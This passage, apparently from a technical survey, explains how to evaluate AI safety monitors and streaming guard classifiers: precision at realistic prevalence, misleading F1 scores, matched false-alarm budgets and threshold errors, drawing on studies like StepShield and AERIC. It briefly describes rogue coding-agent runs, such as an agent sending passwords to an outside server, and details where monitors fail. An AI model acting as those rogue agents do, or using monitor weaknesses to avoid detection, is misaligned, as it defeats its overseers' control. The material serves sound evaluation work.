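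The recalculation changes how the models compare. On the half-unethical test set, Gemma3-27B had a higher average F1 than GPT-5.4 (0.839 against 0.815) and missed fewer of the unethical plans (14% against 31%). At 8% prevalence, however, its precision was 35%, while GPT-5.4's was 100%. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms in the sample, but a true false-alarm rate of 0.3% would reduce its precision to about 95%. Even then, nearly all of its alarms would be right, while most of Gemma's would be wrong. No model in the study both missed at most 25% of unethical plans and reached a precision of 70%. The 8% figure is only a stand-in, as the paper acknowledges, because it describes what users ask for rather than how often agents misbehave.

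*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on runs of AI coding agents. In a rogue run, the agent departs from its authorised task in a way that causes or risks harm, for example by sending passwords to an outside server. The researchers measured both error rates on 108 rogue and 108 clean runs, then calculated precision for a prevalence of 8.1%, the share of rogue runs in their larger collection of 7,935 runs.

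Their best monitor, LLMJudge, asks GPT-4.1-mini to assess each step. It flagged 95.4% of the rogue runs and 5.6% of the clean ones, so its precision at 8.1% prevalence is

0.954 × 0.081 / (0.954 × 0.081 + 0.056 × 0.919) ≈ 0.60.

On the test set, where half the runs are rogue, the same two rates give a precision of about 94%. Another monitor, StaticGuard, compares each step with 847 fixed text patterns. It caught 86% of the rogue runs but also flagged 78% of the clean ones. At 8.1% prevalence, its precision is 8.9%, so a flagged run is hardly more likely to be rogue than a run picked at random. Its balanced accuracy is 54%.

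The 0.60 precision is uncertain because the 5.6% false-alarm rate comes from only six false alarms in 108 clean runs, with a 95% Wilson interval of 2.6% to 11.6%. With everything else unchanged, precision could be between 42% and 77%. Precision also depends on prevalence. Felicia and colleagues call theirs conservative because other benchmarks have found higher failure rates, such as 23.9% in ToolEmu. But ToolEmu was built to find risky behaviour, and agents doing ordinary work may go wrong much less often. At 1% prevalence, LLMJudge's precision would be about 15%.

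### Estimating prevalence from alarms

An operator who knows a classifier's error rates can in principle work backwards from its flag rate to the prevalence. The flag rate *q* is *πD* + (1 − *π*)*F*, so

*π* = (*q* − *F*) / (*D* − *F*).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Catching One in Five* (2026) applies it to a language model that checks the work of customer-transaction agents. The checker detected only about a fifth of the types of defect it should have found. If such a checker flags 10% of cases, the true defect rate is between 29% and 56%, depending on its exact detection rate and the assumed number of false alarms. On one dataset the checker flagged nothing, so the true rate could not be estimated.

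When harm is rare, the main difficulty in estimating its prevalence from the share of traffic flagged is measuring the false-alarm rate. Suppose a classifier with 65% detection flags 10.55% of traffic. The prevalence is 1% if the false-alarm rate is 10%, but 1.9% if that rate is 9.5%, and 0.1% if it is 10.5%. A test with a few hundred safe streams cannot measure the false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point. Reading a random sample of traffic avoids this problem, but at 0.1% prevalence a sample of 1,000 streams would contain only about one harmful stream.

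### F1 on a test set with only harmful answers

F1 combines detection rate with precision, but how much it penalizes a classifier that flags too much depends on the share of test streams that are harmful. If that share is *π*, a classifier that flags everything has a precision of *π* and an F1 of 2*π*/(1 + *π*), which is 0.02 at 1% prevalence, 0.67 at 50% and 0.95 at 90%. In *PreAct-Bench*, the small model Qwen3-0.6B-Instruct scored exactly 0.667 in all five subject areas. The paper does not comment on this score, which the model would get by calling every plan unethical.

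If every test stream is harmful, no false alarm is possible. Precision is then 1 by construction as soon as the classifier raises a single alarm, and F1 depends only on the detection rate:

F1 = 2*D*/(1 + *D*).

AUROC cannot serve as a check, because it needs safe streams too.

Kavumba and colleagues published results from such a test. They ran their streaming guard, StreamGuard, and the strict version of Qwen3Guard-Stream on 813 answers from Qwen3GuardTest, all of them unsafe. StreamGuard had an F1 of 97.5 and a recall of 95.1%, and Qwen3Guard-Stream had 95.9 and 92.1%. The F1 scores follow from recall alone, by arithmetic that is not in the paper:

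- StreamGuard: 2 × 0.951/1.951 = 0.975.
- Qwen3Guard-Stream: 2 × 0.921/1.921 = 0.959.

Kavumba and colleagues point out that precision is always 100% on this test, so differences in F1 reflect recall. F1 also makes the gap between the two guards look smaller. StreamGuard missed about 40 of the 813 answers and Qwen3Guard-Stream about 64, a difference of 3.0 points in recall but 1.6 in F1. A classifier that flagged every answer would get an F1 of 100 and beat both guards. A reader who sees only the F1 column could easily miss that it reflects only recall here, since F1 normally penalises false alarms.

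Kavumba and colleagues measured false alarms separately, on the harmless answers in XSTest-Resp. These answers share many words with harmful requests, which makes them a hard test. StreamGuard flagged 4.5% of them and Qwen3Guard-Stream 4.6%, so StreamGuard did not get its higher recall by flagging more safe answers there. For other versions of StreamGuard, the F1 on harmful answers was misleading:

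| Version of StreamGuard | F1 on the 813 unsafe answers | Unsafe answers missed | False-alarm rate on XSTest-Resp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version, 8 billion parameters | 97.5 | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Same size, trained on the worst continuation | 98.1 | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Gemma version, 0.3 billion parameters | 97.6 | 4.8% | 11.6% |

The version in the second row learned to predict how harmful the worst of several possible continuations would be, instead of their average harmfulness, which made it more likely to flag an answer. Its F1 on the unsafe answers rose, but its average F1 on six test sets of model answers fell from 81.9 to 79.0. The small Gemma version matched the main one on the unsafe answers but flagged more than twice as many of the harmless ones.

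Even with safe examples in the test, an F1 score describes only one threshold, and the choice of threshold can affect a comparison. The version of Qwen3Guard that judges complete text has a strict mode, which treats "controversial" content as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats it as safe. The largest model's F1 for user requests was 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode on the ToxicChat benchmark, but 91.4 and 76.0 on Aegis. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives an average of 90.0 across seven benchmarks, using the better mode for each, as a note to the results explains. Using either mode throughout gives an average of about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of a competing guard, PolyGuard. The benchmarks define unsafe content differently, so an operator who knows which definition applies can reasonably choose the matching mode, but one who doesn't know should expect an average F1 closer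 to 86.

### Counting alarms at the actual threshold

A published false-positive rate can also be wrong because of how the software calculated it. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, checked the results for DonkeyRail, a public tool that flags an AI agent's reply if its wording is too close to the records the agent retrieved. Such copying can mean the agent is passing on a malicious instruction. For one simple classifier at a threshold of 0.5, the published false-positive rate was 50%. Xiao applied the threshold to the stored scores and counted 23 false positives in 1,500 safe examples, or 1.5%.

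The software had false-positive rates for only certain thresholds and interpolated linearly between them. But the real rate is a step function, which changes only where the threshold passes the score of a safe example. The classifier was a decision stump, which splits all examples into two groups by a single cut-off and so gives only two different scores. Any threshold between those scores produces the same 23 false alarms. At the lower score, the classifier flags everything and the rate jumps to 100%. A threshold of 0.5 lay about halfway between the two scores, so the interpolation gave a rate of about 50%.

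The classifier also caught 1,491 of the 1,495 positive examples. At 1% prevalence, its precision would be about 2% with the published false-positive rate and about 40% with the rate found by direct counting. Interpolation had affected all 21 published configurations. Direct counting changed the false-positive rate in 19 of them and only the detection rate in the other two. Some changes were small. For a classifier that combined three measures of similarity, the false-positive rate fell from 2.2% to 1.9%. Its AUROC stayed at 0.998 because AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so checking only the AUROC would not reveal this kind of error.

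### When a test on harmful streams is appropriate

Researchers can measure some things only on harmful streams, such as how long after the onset of harm an alarm comes and how much harmful text the user sees before it. Safe streams have no onset, so adding them to such a test would not change the result.

A classifier that flags everything would also get a perfect timing result, since an alarm at the first token leaves no exposure. A timing result is therefore informative only together with a false-alarm rate measured with the same threshold and alarm rule. Kavumba and colleagues meet this condition because they required two unsafe verdicts in a row on both the 813 unsafe answers and XSTest-Resp. *AERIC* warns that its results on purely harmful requests are not evidence of balanced classification.

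The safe material also has to be comparable to the harmful material. If the harmful answers are long and come from one model, and the safe ones are short and come from another, a classifier can separate them by length or style. Felicia and colleagues paired each rogue run with a clean run of the same task, so a monitor could not succeed by recognising the task. XSTest-Resp controls for vocabulary in a similar way, but its answers are not matched to the 813 unsafe ones.

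A false-alarm rate measured on deliberately difficult examples should not be used in the precision formula. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* notes that a defence may disturb a larger share of difficult benign cases than of typical ones, and recommends using a rate that reflects the deployment's benign traffic. Suppose a classifier flags every answer that mentions explosives and no others, and 0.5% of safe answers mention them, for instance because they are about mining or fireworks. Its false-alarm rate is 0.5% on ordinary traffic and 100% on safe answers that mention explosives. The operator needs the 0.5% rate to predict how many users the classifier will interrupt, and the 100% rate to see that it cannot distinguish harmful answers about explosives from safe ones.

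## An experiment with a 10% false-alarm budget: AERIC

*AERIC*, a study from May 2026, describes a probe whose threshold is meant to limit false alarms to 10% of safe answers. On two collections of harmful requests, the probe flagged 47% to 74% of the answers within the first 64 tokens. Three existing guard models flagged 7% to 38% of the same answers within that limit. The difference is large, but neither collection contains safe requests, and only the probe had a 10% budget.

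### How the probe computes its score

The probe reads the hidden states of a generator, which itself stays unchanged. The study used two generators, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B-it, and trained a probe for each. At every token, the probe takes the hidden state from the eighth-to-last layer and reduces it to 128 numbers. Three linear formulas, each with 128 weights and a constant, turn these numbers into three scores:

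- The future-hazard score *f* estimates whether harmful content is about to begin. Its training data come from FineHarm, where Li and colleagues marked the harmful parts of each answer. A token is a positive example if the harm begins there or within the next 16 tokens.
- The support score *c* estimates whether the answer is safe, supportive or calming. It counts against an alarm, so that the probe does not interrupt answers that handle a distressing subject responsibly. Its positive examples include harmless answers to harmful requests.
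- The residual score *r* uses the difference between the current hidden state and a stored summary of the request. The training data are safe and unsafe answers to the same requests, and training pushes the unsafe answer's score at least 1 point above the safe one's.

The probe combines them into a raw score, *g<sub>t</sub>* = *f<sub>t</sub>* − *αc<sub>t</sub>* + *βr<sub>t</sub>*, with weights *α* and *β* that gave the best AUROC on development data. It then smooths the raw score with an exponential moving average:

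*m<sub>t</sub>* = 0.3*g<sub>t</sub>* + 0.7*m*<sub>*t*−1</sub>.

The alarm goes off at the first token where *m<sub>t</sub>* reaches the threshold. Suppose the average starts at 0 and the threshold is 1.39, the value used for Qwen. One token with a raw score of 3 raises the average to 0.9, and if the next raw score is 0, the average falls to 0.63. Two tokens in a row with a raw score of 3 raise it to 1.53, which sets off the alarm.

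### Ranking safe and unsafe answers

Two of the test sets contain both safe and unsafe answers. DiaSafety has 1,094 replies from conversations, many of them unsafe only in context. Harmful Advice has 550 answers in which a harmful recommendation may sound mild. On these two sets, the researchers used no threshold and measured only how well each classifier ranked the finished answers. The brackets give 95% bootstrap intervals, computed by repeatedly resampling the test answers.

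| Classifier | DiaSafety, AUROC | DiaSafety, AUPRC | Harmful Advice, AUROC | Harmful Advice, AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on Qwen | 0.714 (0.684–0.743) | 0.634 (0.599–0.673) | 0.858 (0.822–0.893) | 0.961 (0.948–0.972) |
| Probe on Gemma | 0.718 (0.688–0.747) | 0.663 (0.628–0.699) | 0.829 (0.786–0.869) | 0.944 (0.923–0.962) |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 0.683 (0.651–0.713) | 0.641 (0.605–0.681) | 0.822 (0.783–0.858) | 0.952 (0.940–0.962) |
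| WildGuard | 0.686 (0.659–0.712) | 0.601 (0.574–0.629) | 0.678 (0.657–0.701) | 0.871 (0.863–0.881) |
| ShieldGemma | 0.490 (0.456–0.524) | 0.473 (0.444–0.505) | 0.371 (0.317–0.426) | 0.768 (0.743–0.794) |

Both versions of the probe had a higher AUROC than every guard on both test sets. The better version led the best guard by 3.3 percentage points on DiaSafety and 3.6 on Harmful Advice. The intervals overlap, but all classifiers ranked the same answers, so an interval for the difference between two classifiers would be a better test. *AERIC* doesn't report one. The AUPRC results are mixed, with Qwen3Guard-Stream scoring higher than the Qwen probe on DiaSafety and higher than the Gemma probe on Harmful Advice.

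An AUPRC of 0.96 is also less impressive than it looks, because most of the answers in the Harmful Advice test set are probably harmful. Random ranking gives an AUPRC about equal to the share of harmful answers, and ShieldGemma had an AUPRC of 0.77 on this set even though it ranked the answers worse than chance.

The researchers also used the Qwen probe to test what each score contributes. With the future-hazard score alone, AUROC was 0.684 on DiaSafety and 0.687 on Harmful Advice. Adding the support score raised these values to 0.699 and 0.843, and then adding the residual score raised them to 0.714 and 0.858. On Harmful Advice, by far the largest gain therefore came from recognising safe answers. This may be because the future-hazard score is trained to be high just before harm begins, while this test uses the score at the last token, when the harm has usually already begun.

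### What halving the budget does

To find a threshold for the alarms, the researchers used the constrained rule with a budget of *B* = 10%. The detection rate they maximised was trigger@16, the share of harmful calibration answers with an alarm within the first *K* = 16 tokens. Choosing *K* = 8 or *K* = 64 would have led to the same threshold, because the lowest threshold within the budget is best for any *K*. The researchers also calculated thresholds for a 5% budget:

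| Generator | Budget | Threshold | False-alarm rate, calibration data | Trigger@16, calibration data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10% | 1.39 | 10.0% | 89.8% |
| Qwen | 5% | 2.39 | 4.8% | 76.6% |
| Gemma | 10% | 2.66 | 9.5% | 78.9% |
| Gemma | 5% | 3.56 | 4.8% | 68.0% |

Halving the budget to 5% lowered detection within 16 tokens by 13 percentage points for Qwen and 11 for Gemma, with the same probes. For its tests on harmful requests, *AERIC* reports results only at the 10% budget, so it is unclear how far they would have fallen at 5%.

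The paper does not state how many calibration answers there were, but the detection rates are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests 128 harmful answers. The smallest number of safe answers that fits the false-alarm rates is 750, which would give a standard error of only about 1.1 percentage points at a 10% budget. However, the FineHarm calibration split had at most 256 answers, so if 128 of them were harmful, more than 600 of the safe answers must have come from elsewhere. The 10% false-alarm rate applies to this mixture, and the paper does not break it down by source.

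Li and colleagues took the FineHarm answers from an existing dataset and from an uncensored version of Llama, so both generators processed other models' text during calibration. In the tests on harmful requests, the generators wrote their own answers.

### Results on harmful requests

The harmful requests came from two benchmarks. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 requests for things that most people would not want a public model to do, such as writing malware or harassing someone. *AERIC* used 320 of them, without adding tricks to get around a model's safeguards. *SocialHarmBench* (Pandey, Le and colleagues, 2025) contains 585 requests about political and social harm, including propaganda, surveillance and war crimes. One was empty after processing, which left 584.

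The generators were instructed to answer directly, without refusals or safety warnings, and could write at most 128 tokens. Every classifier then evaluated the same answers, so differences in their results cannot come from the text. WildGuard and ShieldGemma checked the growing answer every eight tokens, and Qwen3Guard-Stream checked it continuously. The columns show the percentage of answers with an alarm by token 8, 16, 32 and 64, and the last one shows the average number of withheld tokens.

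| Requests and generator | Classifier | @8 | @16 | @32 | @64 | Withheld tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, Qwen | Probe | 57.5 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 64.4 | 32.5 |
| | Qwen3Guard-Stream | 4.7 | 5.3 | 8.1 | 10.6 | 4.3 |
| | WildGuard | 13.1 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 7.3 |
| | ShieldGemma | 3.1 | 7.8 | 16.6 | 21.9 | 6.8 |
| HarmBench, Gemma | Probe | 34.4 | 35.9 | 40.6 | 46.6 | 23.5 |
| | Qwen3Guard-Stream | 4.4 | 7.5 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 9.3 |
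| | WildGuard | 22.2 | 25.3 | 28.8 | 37.5 | 15.3 |
| | ShieldGemma | 2.8 | 6.9 | 14.7 | 20.9 | 6.4 |
| SocialHarmBench, Qwen | Probe | 63.5 | 64.4 | 65.9 | 68.5 | 32.8 |
| | Qwen3Guard-Stream | 2.7 | 3.9 | 6.5 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| | WildGuard | 11.3 | 11.8 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 6.6 |
| | ShieldGemma | 1.2 | 3.3 | 11.5 | 20.4 | 5.4 |
| SocialHarmBench, Gemma | Probe | 67.6 | 67.8 | 69.2 | 73.6 | 41.9 |
| | Qwen3Guard-Stream | 6.0 | 10.8 | 17.6 | 29.6 | 10.1 |
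| | WildGuard | 26.7 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 33.2 | 15.3 |
| | ShieldGemma | 1.2 | 1.7 | 6.7 | 12.0 | 2.7 |

*AERIC* states that these results "should not be read as balanced classification evidence". The researchers ran the tests to find out whether an alarm comes early enough during generation to keep the rest of the answer from the user. A test with only harmful requests can answer that question, but it cannot show how often the probe would interrupt safe answers.

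The detection rate within 16 tokens was lower than on the calibration data in all four tests. For Qwen, it fell from 89.8% to 58.8% on HarmBench and 64.4% on SocialHarmBench. For Gemma, it fell from 78.9% to 35.9% on HarmBench and 67.8% on SocialHarmBench. The types of harm may explain part of the drop, since a quarter of HarmBench's text requests ask for copyrighted material such as song lyrics, which a probe trained on FineHarm may not have learned to flag. The detection rate on calibration data is therefore a poor predictor of the rate on new kinds of request, even with the threshold unchanged.

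### Harmful requests with harmless answers

The test counts an alarm on a harmful request as a success even if the generator's answer is harmless. Mazeika and colleagues designed HarmBench to judge the answer, and they count a request as successful only if a classifier finds the harmful behaviour in the answer. *AERIC* did not label its answers this way.

Many of the answers may have been harmless. Pandey and colleagues tested older Qwen and Gemma models on SocialHarmBench and found that they gave harmful answers to between 8% and 36% of the requests, depending on the subject. About a fifth of the requests are for an opinion, such as whether a government may censor scientific data to prevent panic, which a model can give without causing harm. The instruction not to refuse probably made harmful answers more common in *AERIC*, but nobody measured by how much. The classifier flagged 68% of Qwen's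 answers, so if 36% of the answers had been harmful, at least 32% of all answers would have been harmless but flagged.

The guards' results make this a real possibility. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged about three times as many of Gemma's HarmBench answers as of Qwen's, which suggests that Gemma's were more openly harmful. But the probe flagged fewer of Gemma's answers than of Qwen's. It may have caught harmful answers from Qwen that the guards missed, or it may have flagged harmless ones. The difference could also come from the probes, since the Gemma probe detected less on the calibration data too. Labels for the answers would help distinguish these explanations.

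### Whether the probe recognises the request or the answer

For Qwen on HarmBench, 206 answers had an alarm by token 64, and in 184 of them (89%) the alarm had come by token 8. The share was 93% for Qwen on SocialHarmBench, 92% for Gemma on SocialHarmBench and 74% for Gemma on HarmBench. De Negri and colleagues use random alarms as a reference because they are equally likely to fall anywhere in an answer. In a 64-token answer, only an eighth of random alarms would fall within the first eight tokens.

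Eight tokens are about half a sentence, which rarely contains much harmful content. The early alarms therefore suggest that the probe is often responding to the harmful request rather than to anything in the answer, though the experiment did not test this. The opening words could also matter, since an answer that starts with "Here is a step-by-step plan" shows that the generator will comply.

Other evidence makes the inference plausible. A generator's hidden states carry information about the request throughout the answer. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that the hidden states at the last token of a request cluster by whether the request is harmful. Recognising harmful requests also helps a classifier fit the training data, because 99% of the harmful answers in FineHarm follow harmful requests. A classifier that flagged every answer to a harmful request, without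 considering the answer, would catch those 99% and flag 37% of the harmless answers. It would exceed a 10% budget on FineHarm, but it might stay within 10% on a calibration set in which few of the safe answers follow harmful requests.

Two of the three scores, however, are meant to prevent this. The residual score learns from safe and unsafe answers to the same request, so recognising the request does not help it, and the support score learns from harmless answers to harmful requests. A test on refusals, where the request is harmful and the answer is not, would show how well these measures worked, but the instruction not to refuse made refusals rarer in *AERIC*.

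In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi asked a similar question about AI agents. They tested whether three methods of reading a model's internal states could warn of a harmful action before the model took it, or whether the readings only reflected the prompt and the situation. They report negative results for all three.

If the probe mainly recognises requests, a classifier that reads only the request could raise the same alarms before the generator writes any tokens. A probe that reads the answer helps an operator in cases that such a classifier gets wrong, such as a harmless-looking request with a harmful answer.

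### False alarms on similar safe requests

A probe that recognises harmful requests by their subject would also flag safe requests about the same subject. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) found this problem in other probes that read hidden states. Its main probes, using thresholds set on other data, blocked most of the harmless requests that matched harmful ones in topic, though they had wrongly blocked few requests on another benchmark. Other classifiers in the study blocked fewer harmless requests but missed many harmful ones.

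*AERIC* has no comparable test, so its false-alarm rate is unknown for prompts such as a historian's question about wartime propaganda. Without that rate, nobody can calculate a balanced accuracy to go with the Qwen probe's 64.4% detection rate on HarmBench.

The comparison with the guards has a related weakness, because the researchers set the probe's threshold to use a 10% budget but kept the guards' native decision rules, which may allow far fewer false alarms. The *SingProbe Technical Report* measured false alarms on five collections of ordinary requests, mostly about mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Its own probes flagged at most 0.04% of the answers on average, and the strongest versions of Qwen3Guard-Stream had similarly low rates. These requests are probably easier than the safe answers in *AERIC*'s calibration set, but a 10% budget may still have allowed Qwen3Guard-Stream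 many more alarms.

The ranking results also suggest that the thresholds account for much of the gap. On DiaSafety and Harmful Advice, the Qwen probe's AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, was 3 to 4 percentage points higher than Qwen3Guard-Stream's. On the HarmBench requests, the same probe raised six times as many alarms. The test sets differ, so these results do not prove that the thresholds are responsible. Comparing every classifier at the same false-alarm rate would show how much of the probe's lead remains.

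### Withheld tokens and answer length

The number of withheld tokens depends on answer length as well as on the classifier. An alarm at token 8 withholds 12 tokens of a 20-token answer and 492 tokens of a 500-token answer.

*AERIC* does not report how long the answers were, but its results put an upper limit on the average length of those with an alarm by token 8. For Qwen on HarmBench, the average of 32.5469 withheld tokens is exactly 10,415 tokens divided by 320, so it almost certainly covers all 320 requests, including those without an alarm. The alarm came by token 8 in 184 answers (57.5%). Even if these answers accounted for all 10,415 withheld tokens, they would have lost an average of about 57 tokens each. At most 8 more tokens had appeared before the alarm, so these answers averaged at most about 65 tokens. The true average must be lower, because answers with later alarms also lost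 tokens. The same calculation gives upper limits of 76 tokens for Gemma on HarmBench, 60 for Qwen on SocialHarmBench and 70 for Gemma on SocialHarmBench.

These answers were well below the limit of 128 tokens. The harmful answers in FineHarm average 416 words, and its harmless answers to harmful requests average 163 words. The instruction to answer directly may have shortened these answers, or many of them may have been brief evasions.

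The same alarms would have withheld far more tokens if the answers had been longer. If all 184 answers had run to 128 tokens, the alarms raised by token 8 would have withheld at least 0.575 × 120 = 69 tokens per request, more than twice the reported figure. At 512 tokens, the figure would have been at least 290. Withheld-token figures from tests with different length limits are therefore not comparable. HarmBench fixed the answer length at 512 tokens because length alone could change the measured success rate of attacks by up to 30%.

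A detection point expressed as a share of the answer also depends on the answer's length. Li and colleagues report that their monitor needed the first 18% of the tokens on average to detect a harmful answer. An alarm at token 8 comes 12% of the way through a 65-token answer but less than 2% of the way through a 512-token one, although the user has seen the same amount of text. Readers need the average length of the uninterrupted answers to interpret either a token count or a percentage.

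The count also assumes that the system stops the answer as soon as the alarm is raised. *AERIC* does not specify what the system should do after an alarm, but mentions asking the user a clarifying question, switching to a safer way of answering and passing the case to a human reviewer. If the text keeps appearing while a reviewer or a second classifier decides, the user sees some of the tokens that the study counts as withheld.

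## Comparing classifiers at the same false-alarm rate

A matched-budget comparison sets every classifier's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate and then compares detection rates. Without this step, a classifier can detect more harm simply because its threshold is lower. *AERIC*'s comparison with the guards omits this step.

### How the order can change

Suppose two invented classifiers, A and B, score the same 1,000 safe and 1,000 harmful streams. Their detection rates depend on the threshold as follows:

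| False-alarm rate | Detection rate of A | Detection rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 40% |
| 2% | 60% | 62% |
| 5% | 68% | 80% |
| 15% | 85% | 92% |

Classifier B detects more harmful streams than classifier A when both have the same false-alarm rate. It detects 62% against A's 60% at a 2% false-alarm rate, 12 percentage points more than A at 5%, and 92% against 85% at 15%. At their native thresholds, A detects 85% and B detects 62%, and A has the higher F1 (0.85 against 0.76), but A's threshold gives 15% false alarms and B's gives 2%.

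With a 1% budget, A leads by 15 points. The two classifiers' curves of detection rate against false-alarm rate cross somewhere between 1% and 2%. A small group of unusual safe streams could cause this. Suppose B gives 15 safe streams, perhaps violent scenes from novels, scores as high as those of the most obviously harmful streams. A 5% budget allows 50 false alarms, so the threshold can be well below these scores. A 1% budget allows only 10, so the threshold has to be above at least five of the 15 scores, and B then misses many harmful streams.

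AUROC does not show the crossing. It is the average detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0% to 100%. If straight lines connect the points in the table, AUROC is about 0.89 for A and 0.93 for B. False-alarm rates below 1% make up a hundredth of the full range, so a classifier that detected nothing at those rates could still have an AUROC of 0.99.

### ToRA, Qwen3Guard-Stream and SingProbe

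Zibakhsh and colleagues compared three streaming classifiers at the same false-alarm budgets: the smallest version of Qwen3Guard-Stream, the probe SingProbe, and their own method, ToRA, which is a compromise between a probe and a separate guard. They set all three thresholds on the same 1,703 safe answers and measured detection on the 813 unsafe answers from Qwen3GuardTest, which Kavumba and colleagues also used. The delay in the table is the median number of tokens between the onset of harm and the alarm. The ToRA figures are averages over three training runs.

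| Budget | Result | Qwen3Guard-Stream | SingProbe | ToRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Detection rate | 84.7% | 71.8% | 83.6% |
| | Median delay, tokens | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| | False alarms on safe BeaverTails answers | 8.6% | 4.8% | 8.3% |
| 1% | Detection rate | 61.0% | 48.5% | 59.5% |
| | Median delay, tokens | 17 | 12 | 8.3 |
| | False alarms on safe BeaverTails answers | 1.9% | 1.3% | 1.8% |

The classifiers rank in the same order by detection rate at both budgets, and each one's rate is 23 or 24 percentage points lower at the stricter budget. The order was different for F1 on eight other collections of model answers, where ToRA averaged 81.4, Qwen3Guard-Stream 80.4 and SingProbe 77.6. For this test, the researchers chose ToRA's threshold to maximise F1 on validation data from two of the sources, while the other two classifiers kept their native rules. ToRA's average AUPRC was also about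 a point higher than Qwen3Guard-Stream's, so the threshold may not explain its whole lead. But on one of the eight collections, ToRA's F1 was 3.2 points lower than Qwen3Guard-Stream's despite a similar AUPRC, which the researchers take as a sign that the threshold matters.

The classifiers' false-alarm rates match only on the 1,703 calibration answers. On safe answers from BeaverTails, a public collection of questions and answers with human safety labels, Qwen3Guard-Stream and ToRA exceeded the 5% false-alarm budget and SingProbe did not. SingProbe's lower detection rate therefore came with only slightly more than half as many false alarms as the other two on this set.

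Qwen3Guard-Stream caught 61.0% of the unsafe answers when it flagged 1.9% of the BeaverTails answers, and 84.7% when it flagged 8.6%. If detection rose in a straight line between these two points, it would catch about 71% at SingProbe's rate of 4.8%, almost the same as SingProbe's 71.8%. The true curve probably lies above the line, because detection usually rises fastest at the lowest false-alarm rates. Qwen3Guard-Stream may therefore be better, but probably by well under the 13 points between 84.7% and 71.8%. The size of any lead depends on which safe answers the researchers use to match the classifiers' false-alarm rates.

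Zibakhsh and colleagues warn that the delays may partly reflect different alarm rules. Qwen3Guard-Stream raises an alarm after two unsafe tokens in a row, while ToRA raises one after a single score at or above the threshold. Requiring a second token adds one token of delay if the next token is also unsafe, and more if the first high scores are isolated. This requirement could explain some of the nine-token gap at the 1% budget. The detection rates are easier to compare because the researchers set each threshold with the classifier's own alarm rule in place.

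They also found that the origin of the labels can favour one classifier. Fixing the false-alarm rate cannot correct for this advantage. On SingStreamBench, a set of 210 answers, SingProbe had an AUROC of 0.986, ahead of Qwen3Guard-Stream with 0.945 and ToRA with 0.928, but the language model that marked where harm begins in this benchmark had also labelled SingProbe's training data. A similar concern applies to the 813 answers on which SingProbe came last, because they come from the developers of Qwen3Guard, and ToRA learned where harm begins from Qwen3Guard-Stream's verdicts.

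### Reasoning before the verdict

Some guards write out an explanation before they give a verdict. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects detection at low false-positive rates, using complete texts rather than streams. They ran language models with and without written reasoning on two tasks: recognising harmful prompts and answers, and recognising hallucinations, which here means answers that the accompanying document does not support. They used the probability of the final label as the score.

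Reasoning usually improved accuracy, but it reduced recall at strict false-positive limits. The clearest case was an 8-billion-parameter model trained to recognise harmful text. With reasoning and a threshold of 0.5, it caught 76.9% of the harmful texts and wrongly flagged 15.3% of the safe ones. When the threshold allowed only 1% false positives, its recall fell to 13.8%, compared with 40.0% for the same kind of model without reasoning.

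Chegini and colleagues attribute the drop to the scores, which reasoning pushed towards 0 or 1 even when the verdict was wrong. In one example, the model's probability that a safe text was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% by the end of the reasoning. If many safe texts score near 1, the threshold must be even higher to keep false positives low, and few harmful texts reach it. On HarmBench, the reasoning model caught 89% of the harmful answers with a 44% false-positive rate, but none when that rate was limited to 1%.

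The curves crossed in the experiment too. Lynx-8B, a hallucination detector, did better without reasoning at false-positive rates below about 1%, but the version with reasoning caught up at higher rates.

Reasoning did help on CovidQA, a set of medical questions, where QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of hallucinations at the 1% false-positive limit with reasoning and 26.6% without it. Chegini and colleagues point out that the reasoning version had a false-positive rate of only 2.4% on this set even at its default threshold, so there were few confident errors to avoid. Averaging the scores from the two versions raised recall to 79.2%. These results are a reason to measure each classifier at the intended budget, since accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 may not predict which version will detect more at that budget.

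### When matching is impossible

Some moderation services return only a verdict, so nobody outside the company can move the threshold. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guards on texts about subjects such as finance, law and social media. It reported F1, recall and false-positive rate instead of AUPRC, because services such as Azure Content Safety and Bedrock Guardrail provide no scores.

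A single pair of recall and false-positive rates for each classifier often doesn't show which is better. On social media messages, WildGuard had a recall of 85.1% and an F1 of 76.0, while LLM Guard, which uses GPT-4o, had a recall of 78.1% and an F1 of 76.8. If half the messages were harmful, these figures imply false-positive rates of roughly 39% for WildGuard and 25% for LLM Guard. WildGuard caught more harmful messages but also flagged many more safe ones, so these rates don't show which would catch more if both had a false-positive rate of 25%. The comparison would be clear only if one classifier had both the higher recall and the lower false-positive rate.

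Two classifiers can still be compared at the same false-alarm rate if only one of them outputs a score. The evaluator measures the false-alarm rate of the classifier that gives only verdicts, then sets the other's threshold to match it. If the verdict-only classifier flags 3% of safe streams, the evaluator compares the two classifiers' detection rates at 3%. This does not show how the verdict-only classifier would perform with a 1% budget. The evaluator could lower its false-alarm rate to 1% by randomly ignoring two of every three alarms, but this would also discard about two-thirds of the correct ones.

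A guard that seems to give only a verdict may still calculate a usable score. If the guard is a language model that writes "safe" or "unsafe", an evaluator with access to it can read the probability of each word. Kang and colleagues chose not to use these probabilities because it is unclear whether they match the real frequency of harm. A matched-budget comparison does not require that match, because it uses only the order of the scores. If a guard gives a probability of 0.9 to texts that are harmful half the time, the evaluator can still count how many safe texts score above 0.9 and adjust the threshold to meet the budget.

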